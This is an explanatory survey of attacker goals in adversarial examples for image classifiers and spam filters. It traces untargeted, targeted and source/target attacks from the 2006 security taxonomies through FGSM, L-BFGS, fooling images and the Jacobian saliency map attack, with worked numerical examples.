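# Attacker goals in adversarial examples for deep networks: untargeted, targeted and universal

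## Classifiers, small perturbations and how an attack is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a barely visible change to a photograph could alter the label an image-recognition network gave it. In one set of the paper's pictures, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Images have been the standard test case since then, although spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness.

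Attackers can want different kinds of wrong output. Someone trying to evade a face-recognition camera succeeds if it outputs any name but their own, while someone trying to pass as an authorised user needs one particular name. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey by Yuan, He and colleagues, uses these two cases to distinguish the aims. A malware author wants only to change the label from "malicious" to "benign". By 2015 the field had names for four such goals. How hard each one is depends on how a classifier assigns a label to an image and on what counts as a small change.

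### From an image to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel (or of one colour in one pixel) on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the layers of the network first compute one score per label. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

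$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier's output label is the one with the largest of these numbers.

Suppose the labels are cat, dog and ship, and the logits for some picture are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The classifier outputs the label "cat", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it outputs, is 0.70.

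A small change to the picture can lower the classifier's confidence without changing the label, as when the output shifts to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and the label is still "cat". At (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) the label has changed to "dog" with low confidence, and at (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) it has changed to "dog" with high confidence. The word "probability" can mislead here, because the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.98 are correct 98% of the time.

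Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image. The classifier divides this space into decision regions, one for each label, though a region may be in several pieces. A decision boundary is the surface where two labels tie for the highest score. An attack starts from a point inside the correct region and moves it across a boundary. Crossing the nearest boundary gives some wrong label, but the region of a particular wrong label may be farther away or behind another region.

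### Three collections of images

Most of the experiments on attacker goals use the same three datasets, two of which are MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, 0 to 9. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), its usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Its ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. With three colour values per pixel, each image is 3,072 numbers.

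ImageNet is much larger. Attack papers nearly always mean the subset from its annual recognition contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document: 1,000 labels and, from 2012 on, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. (The figure of 14,197,122 images belongs to the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 categories. Yuan and colleagues attach it to the 1,000-label set by mistake.)

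The number of labels matters a good deal for attacker goals. An MNIST digit has nine possible wrong labels and an ImageNet photograph has 999. Some ImageNet labels are also more alike than others, since 120 of them are dog breeds. An attacker who wants any wrong label for a picture of a dog can succeed by changing the predicted breed to a similar one, but this doesn't help an attacker who wants "container ship". Yuan and colleagues prefer ImageNet for studying attacks because they consider MNIST and CIFAR-10 too small and simple to be very informative.

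### How small is small

Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves the perturbation, a list of numbers as long as the image. Carlini and Wagner set out the three usual ways to measure it, all from the family of $L_p$ norms:

- L0 counts how many pixels changed at all. In a colour image they count a pixel once, even if all three of its colour values changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
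- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

If an attacker changes a toy image of four grey pixels from (0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6), the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Its L0 norm is 2, its L2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its L-infinity norm is 0.4. If every one of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image shifts by 0.1, L0 is 784, L2 is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and L-infinity is 0.1. The second perturbation is four times smaller than the first in L-infinity but more than five times larger in L2, so a claim that a model withstands "small" changes means little without a norm. Older numbers also need checking, because the "distortion" that Szegedy and colleagues report is an average per pixel (the root of the mean squared change). Their 0.058 for one MNIST network corresponds to a plain L2 distance of about 1.6.

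A perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured by a stated norm. The reasoning is that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so a correct classifier should not change its answer. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should certainly ignore anything finer than that. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

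In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded attacker a highly limited model of real threats. A malware author, for instance, can change as much of a file as they like provided the program still does its damage. The researchers keep the model because it is precise enough to test, and because a classifier that fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

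### What the gradient tells an attacker

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function gives a high number when the output is wrong for a given label, and the gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each of the network's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, so each entry corresponds to one pixel value. If an entry is positive, brightening that pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does.

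Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Compute the gradient for the true label, then move every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction its sign points:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters and $y$ the true label. To push the prediction towards a chosen label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and steps in the opposite direction.

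They argue that so crude a step works because networks behave almost linearly, and in a linear function many tiny changes add up. In the cat example the gap between the top two logits was 1.26. Suppose that gap were a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.5. Shifting each pixel by only 0.01, always in the harmful direction, would move the gap by 0.01 × 0.5 × 784 = 3.92, about three times what the attacker needs. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast on MNIST, where networks still classified about half the digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable. Perturbations chosen by optimisation, with a distortion near 0.06, brought accuracy to zero.

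With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got a simple softmax classifier to mislabel 99.9% of test digits, at an average confidence of 79.3%. A stronger maxout network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the perturbation budget after each one. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence supports this for the networks they tested, though they acknowledge that gradient methods could miss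 rare points with much higher loss.

All of this assumes white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption realistic because an attacker can train a substitute model and transfer the attack to the target. Carlini and colleagues also cite the old rule of cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse is not always true.

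### Two ways to pose the problem, and two ways to score it

An attacker can look for the smallest change that reaches the goal:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ reaches the goal}$$

Or the attacker can accept a budget and do as much damage as possible within it:

$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

In both cases, $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. In the minimum-norm problem, the attacker's goal is a constraint, either "the label is not $y$" or "the label is $t$", and changing the constraint changes the solution. In the fixed-budget problem, the goal determines the choice of loss.

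Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem of finding the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier output a chosen label. They could not solve it exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, and searched for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example. The problem has an exact solution when the boundary is flat. For a two-label classifier with score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest step to the boundary is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -1$ and $x = (0.5, 0.5)$, the score is 2.5 and the step is (−0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and leads to (0.2, 0.1), where the score is zero. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack called DeepFool, which repeats this calculation on a real network, treating the boundary as flat at each step.

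*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack methods, points out that the minimum-norm problem is the harder one because the attacker has to find an adversarial example and also shrink its perturbation. Knowing the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image lets us calculate the model's accuracy at any perturbation budget, an advantage that *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) stresses.

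Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, within a given budget. The other common score is the average or median smallest distance. The scores can disagree, as two invented models with five test images each show:

| | Smallest fooling distance, image by image | Mean | Median | Robust accuracy at 0.03 | At 0.06 | At 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
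| Model A | 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.05 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.052 | 0.08 | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Model A has a better mean but a worse median, and the lead changes twice as the budget grows. Rankings of real models also change with the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget on models from RobustBench, the standard public ranking. They found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under L-infinity.

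Any measured robust accuracy is also an upper limit, because the attack may have been too weak to find a perturbation that exists. RobustBench therefore relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another, though Scionis and colleagues report that their own combinations of attacks match or beat it on most of the defences they tested. Robust accuracy doesn't depend on which wrong label the network gives, so mistaking one spaniel breed for another counts as much as mistaking a spaniel for a ship.

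Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems, in which the attacker raises the loss within the budget and the trainer adjusts the parameters to lower the resulting loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it earlier with their one-step attack. Their maxout network's error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

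## 2006–2014: attacker goals in spam filtering and in the first deep-network attacks

Security researchers were sorting attacks on machine learning by goal several years before anyone attacked a deep network. One of their terms was "targeted", but it meant something different then. The classifiers they studied mostly had two labels, so they rarely had to ask which wrong label an attacker wanted. This began to matter when researchers started altering images to fool networks with ten or a thousand labels, and at first they did not treat it consistently.

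### What "targeted" meant to security researchers

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed three axes for describing an attack on a learning system. Its running example was an intrusion detection system, which labels network events "normal" or "intrusion". The influence axis describes the attacker's access. A causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory attack looks for mistakes the trained system already makes. The security-violation axis describes the damage. An integrity attack gets an intrusion accepted as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, where the attacker cares about one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker has a looser goal such as "any false negative".

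Adversarial examples are exploratory attacks in this scheme, since the attacker alters an input to a trained classifier. In 2006 the word "targeted" described the input, but it now describes the output the attacker wants. Someone who alters one particular photograph and accepts any wrong label is making a targeted attack in the 2006 sense and an untargeted one in today's sense. Someone who wants the label "ostrich" and doesn't mind which photograph receives it is making a targeted attack only in today's sense.

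Barreno and colleagues analysed one targeted attack mathematically. Their detector accepts as normal everything within a fixed radius of the average of its training data, and it retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular packet that lies outside this sphere. The best strategy is to submit points on the edge of the sphere in the packet's direction, so that each retraining moves the centre closer to it. If the attacker supplies all the training data and submits one point per round, the centre moves 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … radii. Moving it three radii takes 11 points, and moving it five takes 83. The difficulty depends only on how far away the packet is, because the only label the attacker can want for it is "normal".

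In 2010 the same group, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated the scheme with attacks on a spam filter:

| Kind of attack | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Mis-train the filter to let one particular spam through | Mis-train it to let through any of several variants |
| Causative, availability | Mis-train it to block one certain message | Mis-train it to block normal email in general |
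| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Try many spams and use any that gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Forge one person's address on spam, so that replies flood their inbox | Do the same to any of several people |

They also tested an indiscriminate and a targeted attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns a spam score for each word and combines the scores to classify an email as spam, ham (legitimate mail) or unsure. In both attacks, the attacker sends emails that enter the filter's training data labeled as spam, so that the filter learns to associate their words with spam. In the indiscriminate "dictionary attack", these emails contain a huge list of common words. In the targeted "focused attack", the attacker guesses the words of one legitimate email that the victim is about to receive, perhaps a customer's order to a competitor, and sends spam containing them.

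A dictionary attack using words from Usenet discussion groups left only 47% of legitimate mail classified as ham when attack emails made up 1% of a training inbox of about 1,000 messages. The focused attack did more damage to the one message it aimed at. When the attacker had guessed half the words, only 5.8% of the chosen messages were classified as ham, 23% as spam and 71% as unsure.

The attacker's goal also affected how well a defence worked. Barreno and colleagues trained the filter with and without each new message, and discarded any message that made the filter noticeably worse on a quiz set of emails with known labels. This removed every dictionary email, but only 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The researchers thought this was probably because a focused attack harms one future message,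 which may look nothing like the messages in the quiz set. When the attacker had guessed every word, the filter still marked 66% of the chosen messages as spam, even with the defence.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) kept the three axes and added the theft of private information to the list of security violations. It still used "targeted" in the older sense, for an attack aimed at "a single or small set of target points".

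### Two labels leave no choice of wrong label

Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to two labels because they considered their treatment of errors hard to generalise to more. They also noted that most security systems make a single basic distinction. Even SpamBayes, which has three labels, mainly separates messages the user will see from messages the user won't.

With $k$ labels, one of them correct, there are $k-1$ wrong ones. If $k$ is 2, "any wrong label" and "this wrong label" are the same goal. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, give a clear example. Their labels are +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate, and the classifier computes a score $g(x)$ and outputs −1 when the score is below zero. Starting from a malicious input $x_0$, the attacker solves

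$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{such that } d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

where $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget. The formula contains no label at all. Lowering the score moves the input away from "malicious" and towards "legitimate" at once.

The attacker still chooses how far past the boundary to go. A score just below zero would count as evasion, but Biggio and colleagues argue that the defender could stop such inputs by shifting the threshold slightly. Their attacker therefore pushes the score as low as the budget allows, to get a high-confidence wrong answer.

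They demonstrated this on MNIST by altering a "3" until a linear classifier trained only on those two digits labelled it "7". They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, about enough to turn 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. After 500 steps the classifier reliably labelled the image "7", although it only weakly resembled one, because a classifier with two labels assigns "7" to any image sufficiently unlike a "3". They then added a "mimicry" term that rewards similarity to known examples of the other class. The classifier's score fell more slowly, but the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. So even with only two labels, an attacker could aim either to leave one class or to imitate the other, and the resulting images looked quite different.

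In the main experiment, the detector classified PDF files by counting about 100 keywords in each file's structure. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Linear classifiers nearly always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks resisted the plain attack better, because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary and the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Adding the mimicry term gave the attacker a direction, and the networks' error rate rose. Biggio and colleagues measured success as the share of malicious files that passed as legitimate, with the detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. This measure fixed the starting class as well as the final label, since nobody in their scenario wants a harmless file to look malicious.

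According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), the two goals became distinct when the group later extended the attack to classifiers with many labels. The group introduced the terms error-generic for attacks that aim for any wrong label and error-specific for those that aim for a chosen one.

### A chosen label in the formula, any error in the tables

The minimum-norm problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013 allowed for $k$ labels from the start. Given an image $x$ made of $m$ numbers, a classifier $f$ and a label $l$ that the attacker picks, the perturbation $r$ solves

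$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that } f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

If $l$ is the label the network already gives, the answer is no change at all, so the problem only matters for other labels.

The condition $f(x+r)=l$ is hard to handle directly, because a label either flips or doesn't and gives no gradient. The researchers' weighted sum replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_r\; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{such that } x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

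The loss is computed for the attacker's label $l$, so reducing it makes the network more confident in $l$. The constant $c$ sets how much weight goes to keeping the change small. For each value of $c$, Szegedy et al. solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Later researchers named the procedure the L-BFGS attack. It would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

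Suppose the change $r$ is a single number, the network outputs $l$ when $4r - 2$ is positive, and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-(4r-2)})$. The smallest successful change is then just over 0.5. Minimizing $c|r|$ plus the loss gives $r = 0.775$ when $c = 1$, which succeeds but is larger than necessary. It gives $r = 0.225$ when $c = 3$, which fails, and $r = 0.5$ when $c = 2$, which is exactly on the boundary. The closest adversarial example therefore comes from the largest $c$ that still produces the label $l$. Szegedy and colleagues describe searching for the minimum such $c$, which would fit a formula where $c$ multiplies the loss, but in theirs it multiplies the size of the change.

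This is a targeted attack in the modern sense, and the paper's ostrich pictures are examples of it. The researchers made them from randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, an ImageNet network, had classified correctly. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

In their main MNIST experiments, the researchers report the distortion needed to bring a network's accuracy to 0%, which happens as soon as every digit gets any wrong label. The distortions range from 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers to 0.14 for a linear classifier with very heavy regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small). The researchers don't explain how they picked the target label $l$ in these runs. An attacker who wants any error could solve the problem for all nine wrong digits and keep the smallest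 perturbation, while an attacker who picks $l$ at random would usually need a larger one, so it is unclear whether 0.058 is the distance to the nearest wrong label or to one chosen in some other way. Their abstract adds to the confusion by describing the perturbations as maximising the network's prediction error, which is the goal of an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

They counted errors in the same way when they tested adversarial examples on other networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and built adversarial examples on a network trained on one half. These examples caused 26.2% errors in a network of a different shape trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. Both networks made about 2% errors on unaltered digits. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98%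 and 43%, while random noise of that size caused fewer than 3% errors. These results are strong evidence that adversarial examples carry over between networks. But the researchers counted a "3" that the second network called "8" as a success even if the attacker had wanted a "7", so the results don't show whether the chosen label carries over too.

A third experiment in the paper used a detector that only had to tell cars from everything else, so each image had only one possible wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues called all of these cases adversarial examples and had no separate names for them.

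### One step away from the true label

The one-step fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is untargeted. It raises the loss for the true label $y$ instead of lowering the loss for a wrong one. That loss is usually $-\log F(x)_y$, so raising it lowers the probability of $y$ without specifying which label should gain.

Untargeted and targeted steps push the logits in different directions. The gradient of the loss for each logit is that label's probability, minus 1 for the label named in the loss. The picture in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for ship. An untargeted step raises the loss for "cat", which pushes the three logits in the proportions (−0.30, +0.20, +0.10). Both wrong labels gain, and "dog", already the second most likely label, gains more. A targeted step that lowers the loss for "ship" pushes them in the proportions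 (−0.70, −0.20, +0.90), so the logits for both "cat" and "dog" are pushed down. The effect on a real image also depends on how the pixels feed into the logits, but an untargeted step tends to favour labels that already have a relatively high probability.

When there are only two labels, the method again has only one possible outcome. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which is a linear classifier, on the digits 3 and 7, the same pair used in the earlier evasion experiment. For such a model, a single step is provably the most damaging change within an L-infinity budget. With a budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

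With ten labels, the researchers counted any misclassification as an error and reported the average confidence of the wrong answers, as in the MNIST figures given earlier (89.4% errors at 97.6% confidence for the maxout network). On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed images, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, with an average probability of 96.6% for the wrong labels. The attack aims only to raise the loss on the true label, so the high confidence was a side effect. The researchers attributed it to the networks' nearly linear behaviour, since a linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in the same direction.

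Another of their models shows why the second number is useful. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives a high score only to inputs close to a pattern it has learned. Their RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A user who ignored low-confidence answers would have avoided most of these errors. The figures for the two kinds of network aren't strictly comparable, because a softmax with ten labels always gives its top label a probability of at least 10%, while the RBF network's scores can be lower because they don't have to add up to 1.

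In an untargeted attack, the attacker doesn't choose the wrong label, but the label isn't random. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple softmax classifier on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would have matched about 11% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so the same change pushes them towards the same mistake.

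### A target label and no true one

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated "fooling images", which were meaningless to people but which a network classified as familiar objects with near-certainty. One example is television static labelled "motorcycle". Each fooling image has a target label, but it has no correct label and no original photograph from which to measure a perturbation. Accuracy and perturbation budgets therefore don't apply, so the researchers measured success by the network's confidence in the target label.

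Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each label. In each round, it picks one of these images at random, makes a random change to it and runs the network on the result. If the mutated image scores higher than the current best image for any label, it replaces that image, so a descendant of the best lizard image may become the best dog image.

In one version the algorithm mutated each pixel separately, which produced images that looked like static. On MNIST these reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet was much harder. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although 45 labels had images with at least 99%. In another version, small networks computed each pixel's colour from its position, which gave regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes. These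 reached a median of 88.11% on ImageNet after only 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent, which starts from a nearly blank image and follows the gradient of the target label's probability, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

The pattern-based images had the most trouble reaching ImageNet's dog and cat labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned these classes better because it saw more pictures of them. The softmax may also be the cause, because an image gets high confidence as a Japanese spaniel only if it doesn't also look like a Blenheim spaniel. If so, an attacker who wants a particular label also has to beat all the similar labels, unlike an attacker who would accept any spaniel.

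Some fooling images received the same label from a second network. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, and GoogLeNet did the same for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would match 0.1% of the time.

They also tried retraining the networks with fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, evolved images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

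Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that generating a fooling image for a specific label is harder than finding one for any label. They fed random noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and counted an error whenever it gave some label a probability above 0.5. Without any optimisation, 93.4% of the samples produced errors. But the network classified 49.7% of these as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks, so an attacker who wanted one of those labels could not have relied on noise alone. A single gradient step towards the chosen label succeeded on every attempt for trucks and on 75.3% of attempts on average over the ten labels. "Airplane" was the hardest, at 24.7%, so an attacker who kept drawing new noise would need about four attempts. The researchers warned that the method may work less well with more labels, because a step that raises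 the score of the chosen label can also raise the score of another.

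## 2015: four named goals and an attack for every pair of labels

By the end of 2014, researchers had made networks give wrong labels, chosen labels and confident labels for pure static, but they had no agreed names for these aims. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues named four attacker goals. They followed the usual approach in security research, asking what an attacker wants and knows. They also built an attack that aims at one chosen label from its first step, and used it to try all 90 ways of turning one MNIST digit into another.

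### The four goals

Papernot and colleagues define each goal in a sentence, without a formula. Let $x$ be an original input, $y$ the label the network gives it, $x'$ the attacker's input and $t$ a label the attacker picks. Their definitions then amount to these conditions:

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | A less certain answer | $\max_i F(x')_i < \max_i F(x)_i$ |
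| Misclassification | Any label except the original one | $\text{label}(x') \neq y$ |
| Targeted misclassification | Some input that gets the label $t$ | $\text{label}(x') = t$, with $x'$ free |
| Source/target misclassification | The label $t$ for a given input of another class | $\text{label}(x+\delta) = t$, with $x$ fixed, $y \neq t$ and $\delta$ small |

In the paper's digit example, an attacker achieves targeted misclassification by creating a pattern of speckles that the network labels "3". The attacker achieves source/target misclassification by adding a few speckles to an existing picture of an 8 until the network labels it "3".

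Papernot and colleagues sorted earlier work by these goals. They classed the ostrich pictures of Szegedy and colleagues as source/target misclassification, because each began as a photograph of something else, and the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues as targeted misclassification, because they have no source class. Most later papers use "targeted" for attacks that force a chosen wrong label on a real image, which Papernot and colleagues would call source/target.

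A goal on the list doesn't always include the one before it, although the order suggests it does. Suppose an attack shifts the cat picture's probabilities for cat, dog and ship from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). It achieves misclassification but not confidence reduction, because the network's confidence in its label rises from 0.70 to 0.98. If we instead measured the probability of the original label, which drops to 0.01, the attack would achieve both goals. So would any attack that changes the label when the network starts out more than 50% confident. But Papernot and colleagues describe the purpose of confidence reduction as making the class ambiguous, and a score of 0.98 for "dog" isn't ambiguous.

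### Goals against knowledge

The second half of the scheme ranks attackers by what they know, from most to least:

- **Architecture and training tools.** The attacker knows the network's layers and parameters, its training data, and the algorithm and loss function that trained it.
- **Architecture.** The attacker knows the layers and parameters only.
- **Training data.** The attacker can collect data similar to the training set and train a substitute network on it.
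- **Oracle.** The attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs. Papernot and colleagues compare this to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher.
- **Samples.** The attacker has a collection of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs, as in a known-plaintext attack.

A chart lists the four goals along the horizontal axis, in order of increasing complexity, and the five kinds of attacker down the vertical axis, in order of decreasing knowledge. A diagonal arrow shows the direction in which attacks get harder. The chart contains no measurements, and Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that most of the combinations had not yet been studied. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a survey from 2018, nevertheless reproduced the scheme, with a second chart for attacks that tamper with training data.

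Papernot and colleagues place their attack in the top right of the chart, at source/target misclassification with knowledge of the architecture. They put the gradient attacks of 2013 and 2014 one level higher in knowledge because those attacks use the training loss. This difference matters little in practice, because an attacker who has the parameters can choose a loss function and compute its gradient without the training data.

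### The forward derivative

To show how the new attack works, the researchers trained a tiny network on the logical AND function. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should be 1 only if both inputs round to 1. At (1, 0.37) the network's output was 0.11, which is correct. At (1, 0.43) it was 0.95, which is wrong because 0.43 still rounds to 0. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input has a sharp spike in this region and is close to zero elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change in that input will change the output a lot.

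For a classifier with many labels, the corresponding object is the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. It is a table with one entry for every pixel and every label:

$$\nabla F(x) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

An MNIST network has 784 pixels and 10 labels, so the table has 7,840 entries. The researchers compute it by working out how each pixel affects the first hidden layer, then the second, and so on up to the output.

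The loss gradient in the fast gradient sign method combines a pixel's effects on all the label scores into one number. The Jacobian keeps those effects separate, so an attacker can look for pixels that raise the score of one chosen label and lower the rest.

### From the derivative to a pair of pixels

The attack, which later papers call JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack), gives every pixel a score for the target label $t$:

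$$S(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j\neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the network's output for the target label and lowers its combined output for the other labels. These scores, one per pixel, form the adversarial saliency map. An attacker who darkens pixels uses a map with both conditions reversed.

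In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues used logits for $F$ because the softmax step produces extreme derivatives that make the map less accurate. Another reason to prefer logits is that softmax makes the two conditions equivalent. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum of the derivatives over the other labels is the target derivative with its sign changed, and the score is the square of the target derivative. With logits the two conditions are independent. Yuan and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on softmax outputs as well, so results for "JSMA" don't always come from the same procedure. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) distinguishes four versions, depending on whether the attack uses logits or probabilities and whether it brightens or darkens pixels.

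Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs, adding up the derivatives of the two pixels first. Papernot and colleagues give an example:

| | Effect on target label | Effect on all other labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because the other labels rise |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because the target label falls |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

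The two pixels in a pair compensate for each other's small flaws. Larger groups could do this better, but an MNIST image has about 80 million possible triples, compared with 306,936 pairs. Even pairs take a lot of computation as images grow. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image form 4.7 million pairs, and Yuan and colleagues describe the attack as very slow.

The full procedure repeats four steps:

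1. Compute the forward derivative for the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that the attack hasn't used yet.
3. Set the best pair to full white and remove both pixels from the search.
4. Run the network on the new image. Stop if it gives the label $t$, if the number of changed pixels has reached a cap, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

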